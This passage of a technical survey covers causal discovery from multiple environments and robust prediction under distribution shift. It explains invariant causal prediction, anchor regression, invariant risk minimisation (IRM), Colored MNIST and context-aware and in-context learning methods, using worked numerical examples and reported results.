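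3. What remains is a difference for S1, whose derivative we can call a_e, and a difference for S2, whose derivative we can call b_e. Differentiating the whole expression by X2 gives (∂S2/∂X2)·b_e. Differentiating it by X1 gives a_e + (∂S2/∂X1)·b_e.
4. For each variable, divide the result for the first auxiliary environment by the result for the second. For X2, the factor ∂S2/∂X2 cancels and leaves b_1/b_2, which depends only on S2 and is therefore independent of X1. For X1, the ratio depends on both noise terms, so it is not independent of X2.

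The effect is therefore the variable whose ratio is independent of the other variable. The method needs one auxiliary environment to cancel the term for f and another to cancel the slope. With more variables, the learner looks for a variable whose ratio is independent of all the others. That variable has no effects in the graph, so the learner places it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats the search. Once the order is complete, known methods can fill in the arrows.

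The last assumption in the list is demanding because it requires every noise term to shift. Environments A and B from the running example do not meet it because the noise in Y has variance 1 in both, which is also why ICP succeeds there. The theorem also excludes interventions that replace a function, such as deleting a gene. Montagna and Locatello show that unshifted noise terms can be detected from the data, but they do not establish which parts of the graph remain identifiable in that case.

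Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm based on the proof on simulated data with three environments of 3,000 samples each. They measured the share of true arrows that the estimated causal order would forbid, which was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for 20. Established methods for single-environment data did no better than a random order. But no single-environment method can succeed on the kind of data they simulated, so the comparison confirms that multiple environments help, but not that this algorithm uses them better than others would. They describe it mainly as a check on the theory.

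They also prove that the same assumptions identify both the graph and the functions if the range of possible noise values is connected. In principle, a learner could then predict the effects of interventions it has never seen, which connects this result to the claim that causal knowledge makes predictions robust. But the proof assumes exact knowledge of the three distributions, and the algorithm's errors at 20 variables show that a few thousand samples can fall far short of that.

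### When the system influences the context

A context variable might be the hospital where a patient is treated. If doctors send severe cases to a specialist hospital, severity influences the context, and comparing hospitals can mislead.

Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, using a simplified example of soil moisture. Rainfall and latent heat flux, the heat carried away by evaporating water, both influence soil moisture. When the soil is dry, there is also a feedback between moisture and heat flux. Whether the soil is dry or wet is therefore a context that changes the causal relations and is also a result of the other variables.

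An analyst who wants to know how the system works in dry conditions might use only the data from dry soil. This creates a false link between rainfall and heat flux. To see why, suppose that rain and evaporation are each high or low with equal probability, independently of each other, and that the soil is wet only when rain is high and evaporation is low. Among the dry cases, evaporation is high in all of those with high rain but in only half of those with low rain. The two are now related, although neither affects the other. (This is the same kind of selection that arises when a dataset contains only people admitted to hospital.)

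Pooling the dry and wet data avoids the false link, and JCI allows the system to influence the context as long as the analyst does not assume otherwise. But pooling produces one graph for both contexts. That graph includes the feedback without showing that it exists only in dry soil, which a drought forecaster may need to know.

Günther and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses between the two kinds of data for each independence test. It builds on the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the pair is independent given some set of other variables. The new algorithm produces a separate graph for each context. If the set of other variables in a test includes the context variable, the test uses only data from that context. Otherwise it uses the pooled data.

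This works because the two problems occur in different parts of the graph. Selection creates false links among the causes of the context variable, while real differences between contexts appear among the variables it directly affects. For a variable that the context variable directly affects, the right set includes the context variable, so the algorithm uses data from one context. For a cause of the context variable, the right set leaves the context variable out, so the algorithm uses all the data and avoids selection. Neither case requires extra tests.

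The guarantee requires that there are no hidden common causes, that each context has no cycles on its own, and that any cycles in the combined graph come only from arrows that reverse between contexts. The chosen context variable must also be the one that changes the mechanisms. A link can also seem to disappear in one context because the data there include too few of the values at which it has an effect. Suppose Y depends on temperature only above a threshold, and one context contains almost no temperatures that high. Y will look independent of temperature there, although the mechanism is the same everywhere. A model that leaves out the link will predict Y well at that context's usual temperatures but poorly in a heatwave.

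In simulations with eight variables, the algorithm found fewer false links than separate analyses of each context. Its advantage over pooling and over a simpler combination of pooled and separate analyses was much less certain when it had no prior knowledge of the links to the context variable. Günther and colleagues attribute this to the statistical test they used for data that mix categories and continuous values. In a smaller experiment with a more flexible test, all the methods found fewer false links.

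### Algorithms pretrained on simulated environments

The methods so far rely on tests that people derived from explicit assumptions. Another option is to train a neural network on many simulated datasets whose causal graphs are known, then apply it to new data. *TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulations that vary in graph, mechanism, noise and sample size. The network takes a table in which each value is marked to show whether someone intervened on that variable in that example, and it outputs a probability for each possible arrow in the graph. The marks are a detailed form of context, since they record which variable an intervention acted on as well as which examples belong together.

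(The similarly named models in Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), *Causal Foundation Models*, have a different task. They also learn from simulated data, but they estimate how much a given treatment changes a given outcome. The user has to say which variable is the treatment, so these models do not discover the graph.)

Li and colleagues compared TabCausal with other methods on simulated systems of 5, 10 and 20 variables. Each dataset had 1,000 samples. In one version all the samples were observational, and in the other 200 came from interventions. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows the average for seven real datasets with interventions, including the protein data.

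| Method | Simulated, observational only | Simulated, with interventions | Real, with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| AVICI (pretrained) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| SEA (pretrained) | 0.65 | 0.61 | – |
| GIES | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| SDCD | 0.45 | 0.64 | – |
| IGSP | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The benefit of interventional data depended on the algorithm. With the total number of samples held constant, TabCausal, AVICI, GIES and SDCD improved considerably when a fifth of the samples came from interventions, but SEA and IGSP did slightly worse.

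On the real datasets, TabCausal still had the highest F1 score, but that score fell from 0.95 to 0.42. TabCausal did worse than AVICI on another measure, which counts the pairs of variables for which the estimated graph gives wrong predictions about interventions. It averaged 147 errors, compared with 88 for AVICI. TabCausal's average F1 score on real observational data was 0.32, but six of the 13 datasets in that average had no interventional data, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.42 doesn't isolate the effect of adding interventions.

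Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for assumptions. When several graphs fit the data, the network relies on patterns from its simulations, which may not hold in the real system. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TabCausal does not address hidden common causes, feedback or strong selection effects. It would therefore not protect against the false link in the soil-moisture example.

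## The case for predictors that are optimal in every environment

In environments A and B of the running example, X1, the only cause, predicts less accurately alone than together with the other input. The argument for still using X1 alone is that if a new environment may change the other inputs in any way, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the best one based on the direct causes.

### Why the causes minimise the worst-case error

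Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind. It assumes that:

- The distribution of Y given a certain set of inputs is the same in every training environment.
- That distribution is also the same in the new environment.
- Y is a linear function of those inputs plus independent noise. (A second version of the theorem drops this assumption and covers continuous functions.)

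The new environment may otherwise be anything that meets a technical condition on densities. The direct causes satisfy the first two assumptions if the environments differ only through interventions that do not change the mechanism of Y. Nobody can check the second assumption with training data, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that any useful guarantee about unseen environments needs a similar assumption.

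The proof imagines an adversary who chooses the environment:

1. Take any predictor g that may use all the inputs, and any permitted environment Q.
2. Build a second environment P. It keeps the causes and Y exactly as they are in Q, but draws the other inputs independently of both. P is also permitted, because the relation of Y to its causes has not changed.
3. In P, the other inputs contain no information about Y. The best possible prediction is therefore the mean of Y given the causes, and g cannot beat it.
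4. The error of the causal predictor is the same in P and Q, because it depends only on the causes and Y.

So for every environment, there is another in which g does at least as badly as the causal predictor does in the first. In environment A, for example, the adversary would replace the laboratory reading X2 with unrelated noise of the same variance, 3. The predictor with weights (0.5, 0.5) would then have an error of 2 instead of 0.5, while predicting from X1 alone would still give an error of 1.

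Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the result to models with hidden common causes. Let f be the causal function, which is simply X1 in the example. The error of any other predictor g then has three parts:

error of g = mean of (f − g)² + variance of the noise in Y + 2 × mean of [noise × (f − g)]

For f, only the middle part remains, and it is the same in every environment. Another predictor can do better only if the third part is negative, which requires inputs that carry information about the noise in Y. X2 carries such information in environment A, where the three parts for the weights (0.5, 0.5) are 0.5, 1 and −1.

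An intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables sets the third part to zero. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the possible environments include at least one such intervention, the causal function has the smallest worst-case error. In linear models, this also holds if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction, and the causal function is then the only optimal choice.

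These results compare predictors but don't guarantee that the best one can be learned. If a new environment contains values of the causes outside the training range, the learner has to know how the causal function continues there. Values inside the range are enough to determine a linear function, but not a flexible one. Christiansen and colleagues show that learning in this case requires strong assumptions about the function, and their own method assumes that it continues in a straight line.

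### What the protection costs

In a new environment E, v = 1 and the laboratory reading is independent noise of variance 100, perhaps because the machine is broken. With the weights that are best in A, the prediction error is 0.5·X1, plus the noise in Y, minus 0.5·X2, and its mean square is 0.25 + 1 + 25 = 26.25.

| Predictor | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best weights for A (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 26.25 |
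| Pooled training on A and B (0.38, 0.62) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 39.25 |

The causal predictor, which uses X1 alone, has twice the error of the other predictor in A, but in E the other predictor's error is 26 times the causal predictor's. The causal predictor has the lower average error only if more than about 2% of cases come from E and the rest from A.

Minimising the largest error over the training environments does not give the same protection. With A and B, it would produce the weights in the second row. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, such robust training amounts to pooled training with some environments counted more heavily than others. It prepares a model for mixtures of the training environments but not for E.

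The causal predictor can also have a lower average error than the pooled predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model in which an effect of Y equals γY plus noise, and each environment draws its own γ at random. If γ has mean zero, the pooled predictor's average error over new environments is never lower than the causal predictor's. If the mean is not zero, the causal predictor still has the lower average error once γ varies enough.

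They also tested the idea on the yeast deletions, by predicting a gene's activity in a deletion strain left out of the training data. Their algorithm works like ICP, but picks the invariant set that predicts best instead of taking the intersection of all invariant sets. In 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and pooled regression did well. In 269 other cases the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and pooled regression made severe mistakes more often than the invariant predictor. On a dataset of school results, their method did no better than pooling. They suspect that the schools were too similar for the choice of method to matter.

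Picking the most predictive invariant set also has a risk. If only exposure varies in training, the algorithm selects {X1, X2} and has no protection against E. But if only exposure can ever vary, this is the right choice, since the error is 0.5 in every possible environment. More generally, *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives conditions under which a set called the stable blanket has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors. That set can include effects of Y as long as no intervention disturbs them.

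### Anchor regression, for shifts of limited strength

Real changes are usually limited. Suppose the laboratory reading is never worse than in environment C, where s = 9. The weights (0.9, 0.1) then keep the error at or below 0.9, which is lower than with X1 alone. In environment E, however, their error is 2.01. For interventions on the inputs, Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor with the smallest worst-case error over a set of interventions does at least as well in the worst case as the causal predictor, provided new interventions stay within that set. They also prove that it can do worse than the causal predictor outside the set.

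Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method with an adjustable limit. An *anchor* is a variable that the rest of the system does not influence and that makes the data vary, such as the environment label. The learner needs it only during training. For a linear predictor with coefficients b, let r = Y − b·X be the residual of an example, and let r̄ be the average residual in that example's environment. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

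mean of (r − r̄)² + γ × mean of r̄²

The first term measures errors within environments. The second measures how far the predictions for whole environments are too high or too low, and γ is its weight. With γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as pooled training. With γ = 0, it ignores average differences between environments. As γ grows, the result approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, a standard tool in economics. That estimate equals the causal coefficients if the anchor moves the inputs sufficiently and affects Y only through them.

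Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, this sum is exactly the largest mean squared error over a set of new environments. These environments shift the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, by up to √γ times as much. In their example, two batches of data have A = −1 and A = +1, and a hidden variable H affects both input and target:

- X = A + H + noise
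- Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and anchor regression gives (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared errors are:

| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
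| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal coefficient does better than this version only when the shift is about 3.5 times as large as in training. (If a shift acts on H instead, the causal coefficient loses its guarantee, because H affects Y directly.)

The method responds only to differences in averages. Every variable has mean zero in A and B, so r̄ is zero for any choice of weights. Anchor regression would then return the pooled predictor for any γ, and its error in E would be 39.25.

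The largest application so far is in medicine. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases, and adds a nonlinear version based on decision trees. The anchor methods improved predictions notably, with the largest gains on the databases least like the training data, as the theory predicts. In an earlier intensive-care comparison, many other domain generalisation methods had shown little benefit over simple baselines. The value of outside data depends on how many local patients are available. With few, using only the outside data works best. With more, it is better to refit the outside model, until there is enough local data that the outside data adds nothing.

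Another compromise limits how often a predictor may fail instead of how strong the shifts are. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes *quantile risk minimisation*, which assumes that new environments are drawn at random. It looks for the predictor with the lowest error level that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose 98% of environments are like A and 2% are like E. At 95%, the weights (0.5, 0.5) are better, with a level of 0.5 compared with 1 for X1 alone. At 99%, the level must also cover environments like E, so X1 alone is better, with a level of 1 compared with 26.25 for the weights (0.5, 0.5).

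### Invariant risk minimisation

All these methods assume a table whose columns are meaningful variables. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixel causes which. Any causal relations hold between the objects in the scene, and the learner has to work out what those objects are from the pixels. The same problem arises with text.

Arjovsky and colleagues use photographs of cows and camels as an example. If most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, a network can learn to classify by background and then fail on a cow at the beach. But suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, and 90% in another's. The relation between grass and cows then differs between the countries, which marks it as spurious. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses such variation to learn features, whereas ICP selects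 from the variables already in the dataset.

The model has two parts. A *representation* Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write R_e for the average error in environment e. IRM solves the following problem:

- Choose Φ and w to minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments.
- Allow only pairs for which w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of those environments.

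The problem has two levels because checking the second condition requires a separate minimisation in each environment. In the running example, a representation that keeps both inputs fails the condition because the best weights differ between A and B. One that keeps only X1 passes because the best coefficient is 1 in both. One that outputs zero for every patient also passes, but its error is high, so the first line rules it out.

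With squared error, IRM's condition requires only the mean of Y given the features to be the same in every environment, whereas ICP also requires the noise to be the same. IRM can therefore accept X1 across environments A and D, where ICP found nothing because the noise in Y differs. Arjovsky and colleagues show that if the condition holds in all permitted environments, not only the training ones, the predictor uses exactly the direct causes of Y and has the smallest worst-case error. The permitted environments can differ through any intervention on the inputs and limited changes in the noise of Y.

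Two training environments can be too few for this. With only A and B, the feature 0.60·X1 + 0.44·X2 also passes, because its best coefficient is 1 in both. Its errors are 0.51 and 0.37, so IRM would select it over X1, even though its error in E would be about 21. Adding environment C (v = 1) excludes this feature, because its best coefficient there is about 0.49.

### The practical version, IRMv1

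Solving the two-level problem directly is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. An obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. They reject it because it jumps at exactly the wrong place. If Φ shrinks X2 almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight on it, so the penalty is large right beside the solution and zero at the solution itself. There is a further difficulty if w is free to change. The learner can make Φ smaller and w larger without changing any prediction, and the smoother penalty that they use instead then shrinks towards zero. They therefore fix w at the number 1 and let Φ produce the prediction itself. The result, IRMv1, minimises

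sum over environments of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

- R_e(Φ) is the ordinary error in environment e. With λ = 0, only this term remains and the method is pooled training, with each environment counted equally.
- w·Φ is the prediction multiplied by w. The slope measures how quickly the error would change if all predictions became slightly larger. It is zero when no small rescaling would help.
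- Squaring the slope counts a need for larger predictions and a need for smaller ones equally.
- λ sets how much accuracy the learner gives up for invariance.

For the predictor trained on pooled data from A and B, the slope is +0.28 in A, where smaller predictions would reduce the error, and −0.28 in B, where larger ones would. The two slopes cancel in the average, so pooled training leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they cannot cancel and the predictor is penalized. A predictor that uses only X1 has a slope of zero in both environments and incurs no penalty.

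The penalty tests only whether multiplying the predictions by a constant would improve them, so it is weaker than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* traces several failures of IRM to this difference. The objective can also have several separate solutions, so the result depends on where training starts. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the fixed classifier by giving each environment its own classifier and averaging the classifiers' outputs.

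### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data resembling the running example, with ten causes, ten effects and three environments. It recovered the causal weights more accurately than pooled training or ICP, even when they mixed the inputs together so that no single column was a cause. Their best-known experiment uses images. They built it from the MNIST digits in three steps:

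1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and the label 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%. Someone who reads every digit perfectly is then right 75% of the time.
3. Colour the digit red or green according to the final label, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment. This is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

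Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in training, which is better than shape. In the test environment it is right only 10% of the time. A learner that minimises training error should use the colour, and will then do worse than guessing on the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
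|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 on the test, coming within about six points of a network given no colour information. It used only the division of the images into two environments, in which colour was reliable to different degrees, with no indication that colour was the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues found that its predictions were still not perfectly invariant, especially the most confident ones. They suspect that too few images received such confident predictions to estimate the differences well.

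This founding result for IRM shows that the method can work on raw pixels, but under conditions that suit it unusually well. The designers made colour more predictive than shape, varied its reliability between the training environments, and then reversed its relationship to the label in the test images. If colour had matched the label in 85% of the test images, a rule based on colour would have been right 85% of the time, while even a perfect invariant model would have been right only 75% of the time. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the experiment and found that IRMv1 does better when the spurious correlation varies more between the training environments.

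### IRM in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification, with training sets built so that the strength of the misleading cues differs between environments. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) uses it as a baseline for image classifiers. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the principle itself, arguing that people recognise something as true when it holds across different channels of information.

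Much of the recent work changes the penalty. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, adjust λ during training, which worked better than a fixed λ in most of their tests. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) penalises differences between the best classifiers for each environment, a penalty similar to the distance that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected.

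A common alternative is risk extrapolation (REx), which the review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) presents as a response to problems with IRM. One version penalises the variance of the errors across environments. *RMBRec* (2026) compared REx with two forms of IRM in a system that recommends products from several kinds of user behaviour, and found REx more stable than IRMv1. However, requiring equal errors is different from requiring the same predictor to be best in every environment. A predictor that uses only X1 has an error of 1 in environment A and 4 in environment D because the noise in Y differs. REx would penalise it for that difference, while IRMv1 would not.

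IRM now also appears in general accounts of deep learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it beside pooled training and REx, and warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't differ in the right ways. *CARE* (2026), which predicts people's intentions from their behaviour, adds an IRM-style penalty but cautions that a low penalty does not establish invariance even across the observed groups, and that only tests on new groups can show whether the predictor is stable there.

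## The case for conditioning on the context

In the running example, an invariant predictor discards the laboratory reading, X2, in every hospital, even where the laboratory is excellent. The opposing view is that a learner should keep X2 and work out how much to trust it in each hospital. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025), for instance, proposes a framework for using such information instead of removing it.

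As the earlier discussion of environment C showed, this may take no labelled cases from the new hospital. The variance of X2 is v + 1 + s, so

s = Var(X2) − Var(X1) − 1

Training gives the learner the variance of the noise in Y, which is 1. The learner then uses the best weights for that value of s, which are s/(1 + s) on X1 and 1/(1 + s) on X2.

The table shows the mean squared error in six environments. C has an imprecise laboratory (s = 9 and v = 1). In D the noise in Y has variance 4, and in E the reading is unrelated noise of variance 100. F is a new environment with v = 1 and X2 = −Y + noise of variance 1, as if the laboratory had reversed its scale.

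| Predictor | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled training on A and B | 0.53 | 0.24 | 3.56 | 0.97 | 39.25 | 4.50 |
| Weights from the estimated s | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 1.01 | 3.50 |
| Weights from the estimated s and slope | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In A, B and C the estimate of s is exact, so the error is the lowest possible. In E the learner estimates s = 98 and puts almost no weight on the reading, so it predicts nearly as well as using X1 alone, which is the best predictor there.

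The method fails in F. The variance of X2 is 3, as in A, so the learner again estimates s = 1 and gives both inputs a weight of 0.5. Its error is 3.5, while predicting from X1 alone gives an error of 1. The learner could have detected the change from the covariance of X1 and X2, which is +1 in A and −1 in F.

A more careful learner would use that covariance. X1 influences X2 only through Y, and Y rises one for one with X1, so the slope k of X2 on Y is Cov(X1, X2)/Var(X1). Estimating it again requires no labels. The best weights on X1 and X2 become s/(s + k²) and k/(s + k²), with s now estimated as Var(X2) − k²(Var(X1) + 1). In F the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and the error falls to 0.5.

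But both versions fail in D. The noise in Y and the noise in the reading add up to 5, and unlabelled data can't show how much comes from each. The learner attributes the extra noise to the laboratory and shifts weight away from X2 when it should shift weight toward it. Adapting to context works only if the learner is right about which parts of the system can change.

### Context-aware models

Nobody can write down a formula like this for images, so Müller and colleagues train a neural network to find one. In their context-aware model, a *set encoder* processes a batch of unlabelled examples from one environment and averages the results into a short list of numbers. A second network receives this summary together with the input it has to classify. During training, the environment labels determine which examples go into the same batch. After training, the model needs only a batch of inputs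 from one place, such as a hospital's recent scans. This approach is part of an older line of work called marginal transfer learning.

Müller and colleagues ask when the batch can improve predictions. They answer in terms of *mutual information*. I(A; B | C) measures how much B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C, and it is zero if B adds nothing. Let X be the input, Y the target, E the environment and S the batch. They state three criteria:

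1. The batch adds information about the target: I(S; Y | X) > 0.
2. The batch adds information about the environment: I(E; S | X) > 0.
3. The environment adds information about the target: I(Y; E | X) > 0.

They prove that criterion 1, the goal, holds only if criteria 2 and 3 both do. Other patients' scans are related to this patient's disease only through the environment they share, so the batch can never help more than the true environment label would. If the batch identifies the environment with certainty, it helps as much as the label, and criterion 3 then guarantees criterion 1.

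Without that certainty, criteria 2 and 3 together do not guarantee a gain. In one counterexample, two environments have identical inputs but different rules for predicting Y from low values of X. A third environment has only higher values of X, for which the rule is the same everywhere. A model can use the batch to tell that an example comes from the third environment, but this doesn't help it predict Y, and it can't use the batch to tell the first two apart.

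Under covariate shift, the relation of Y to X is the same everywhere, so criterion 3 fails and context offers no gain. (This applies to ideal predictors. If the true relation is curved and the model can only fit straight lines, context may appear to help because different environments cover different parts of the curve.)

Criterion 2 fails when a single input is enough to identify the environment. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, for example, one image was almost always enough to tell the two training hospitals apart. More images from the same hospital would add almost nothing, since an ordinary network can already use that one image to adjust its predictions to the hospital.

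### Experiments with context-aware models

Müller and colleagues first tested the model on simulated data that meet all three criteria. Within each of five environments, the target rises with the input, but environments with higher inputs have lower targets overall. A single line through all the data therefore slopes downwards, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Because the environments overlap, identifying the source of an input takes a batch of inputs rather than just one. They left out each environment in turn, and the context-aware model did much better than the ordinary one in both the familiar environments and the one left out. Both models were linear, which suited the data. More flexible models sometimes failed when the missing environment lay at the end of the range.

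They also generated images of squares and circles in which an object's true size equals its visible size plus a constant that depends on the environment. Different microscopes could produce such data. The background colours of different environments overlap, so a batch of images again reveals more about the environment than a single image does. Context again helped considerably.

Two common image collections showed no such gain. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and a single picture is almost always enough to tell which kind it is. In OfficeHome, a batch helps identify the environment, but even the true environment label did not improve object classification. Both results agree with the theorem, and one can predict them by training a few ordinary models before building a set encoder.

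### Recognising unfamiliar environments

The batch summary can also show that a new environment is unlike anything in training. Müller and colleagues measure the distance from the summary to its nearest neighbours among the training summaries. They flag the environment as new if this distance exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar batches stay below.

In one test, models predicted bicycle rentals from the weather after training on data that left out winter. With context, the mean squared error rose from 2.09 in the training seasons to 5.7 in winter. Without context, it rose from 2.21 to 6.08. Context barely reduced the error, but the detector separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The same method reached only 0.58 when applied to single examples.

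An alarm lets the learner change predictors. On Colored MNIST, Müller and colleagues used an ordinary network in familiar environments and an invariant one after an alarm:

| Model | Accuracy in familiar environments (%) | Accuracy in the reversed environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.6 | 10.2 |
| Invariant network | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on batches | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Switching, based on single images | 84.0 | 14.0 |

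Switching kept almost all of the ordinary network's accuracy in the familiar environments and all of the invariant network's accuracy in the reversed one. It works because the reversal can be detected from unlabelled images. If we match each colour with the digits it usually accompanies in training, shape and colour agree in 65% to 70% of the training images but in only 30% of the reversed ones. A single image isn't enough to detect the reversal, since every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment. However, the experiment used large batches of 1,024 images. It also assumed that an invariant network was available, and trained that network on images whose colour was unrelated to the label.

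Such a detector can raise false alarms and miss real changes. In the running example, a hospital with unusually varied exposure may look unfamiliar even though the best weights are the same as before. If it resembles A in other respects, switching to X1 alone would double the error from 0.5 to 1. If a hospital's images look familiar but its doctors use a different diagnostic rule, the detector will miss the change because the images don't show it.

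### Learning from the stable features how to use the others

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses an invariant predictor to learn how the spurious feature is related to the target in the new environment, instead of only switching to that predictor. The careful learner used X1 in much the same way to estimate the slope in F.

Suppose that red usually accompanied label 1 in the training environments of Colored MNIST. In the reversed environment, the learner has no labels, but it can predict them from the shape of the digit with 75% accuracy for either label, a rate measured in training. It predicts label 1 for 30% of the red images. If p is the true share of red images with label 1, then 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.30, so p = 0.1. The learner can therefore treat red as strong evidence for label 0, the reverse of what it meant in training.

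It then combines the two sources of evidence. For two classes, it adds the log-odds based on shape to the log-odds based on colour and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise count twice. The paper proves that this gives the best possible classifier, with enough unlabelled data, under three assumptions:

- The relation of the stable feature to the label is the same in the new environment.
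- Within an environment, the stable and spurious features are independent among examples with the same label.
- The stable feature predicts the label better than chance, however slightly.

On Colored MNIST, the method classified 88.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 70.6% before it adapted and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled test images. In a simulation with similar structure, its accuracy was 89.2%, while IRM reached 74.9% and pooled training 9.9%. It also did well in a second simulation that violated the independence assumption, so that assumption may be stricter than necessary.

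On PACS, adaptation added two to three points in each of the four domains, although context had brought no gain on the same dataset. A network that never trained on sketches can't infer how their features relate to their labels just by recognising a picture as a sketch, but the guesses from stable features can supply that information. The method needs a reliable stable predictor to start with, and IRM's penalty helped to produce it in these experiments, so any failure of IRM would also affect the adaptation.

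### In-context risk minimisation

A set encoder compresses a batch into one summary, which may lose useful details of individual examples. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, avoid this with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It reads a sequence of inputs from one environment and predicts the target of each, and it can directly access all the earlier inputs but not their labels. They call the method in-context risk minimisation (ICRM) and compare it to a language model that writes a different poem about gravity for a teenager than for a physics graduate.

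An ideal ICRM model with no context provably makes the same predictions as pooled training. As the context from a training environment grows, the model's error approaches that of the best predictor for that environment, provided the inputs reveal the environment's relevant properties.

For new environments, the theorem assumes that each of two classes forms a normally distributed cluster whose position, shape and frequency depend on the environment. Unlabelled data can show where the clusters are, but the learner has to compare the new environment with the training environments to tell which cluster belongs to which class. Gupta and colleagues prove that optimal prediction is possible if the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its classes swapped. If it is closer to a swapped one, the learner may swap the labels, an error similar to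 the one in F.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a learner can use context without giving up invariance. Suppose a person's risk depends on their own exposure and on the average pollution in their town. A learner given data on one person at a time has to use that person's pollution reading in place of the average. If the reading is correlated with exposure, the learner also misestimates the effect of exposure. A learner that is also given the neighbours' data can compute the average and find a rule that holds in every town. In the running example, the same formula produces the best weights from s in A, B and C, even though the weights differ.

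They tested ICRM on four image datasets. The table shows average percentage accuracy in unseen environments. The last column is for a version trained on sequences that mixed all the environments, so it did not use environment labels.

| Dataset and environments | Pooled training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 images | ICRM trained on mixed sequences, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (writers) | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
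| Rotated MNIST (angles) | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C (types of image damage) | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The handwriting results support the case for context. On FEMNIST, ICRM did no better than pooled training until it was given other characters by the same writer, and most of the gain disappeared when the training sequences mixed writers. Accuracy for the worst writer rose from 59.0% with pooled training to 70.6%. An older method that compresses the context into one summary reached an average accuracy of 84.6%, so only about three points of the gain in average accuracy came from direct access to the individual examples.

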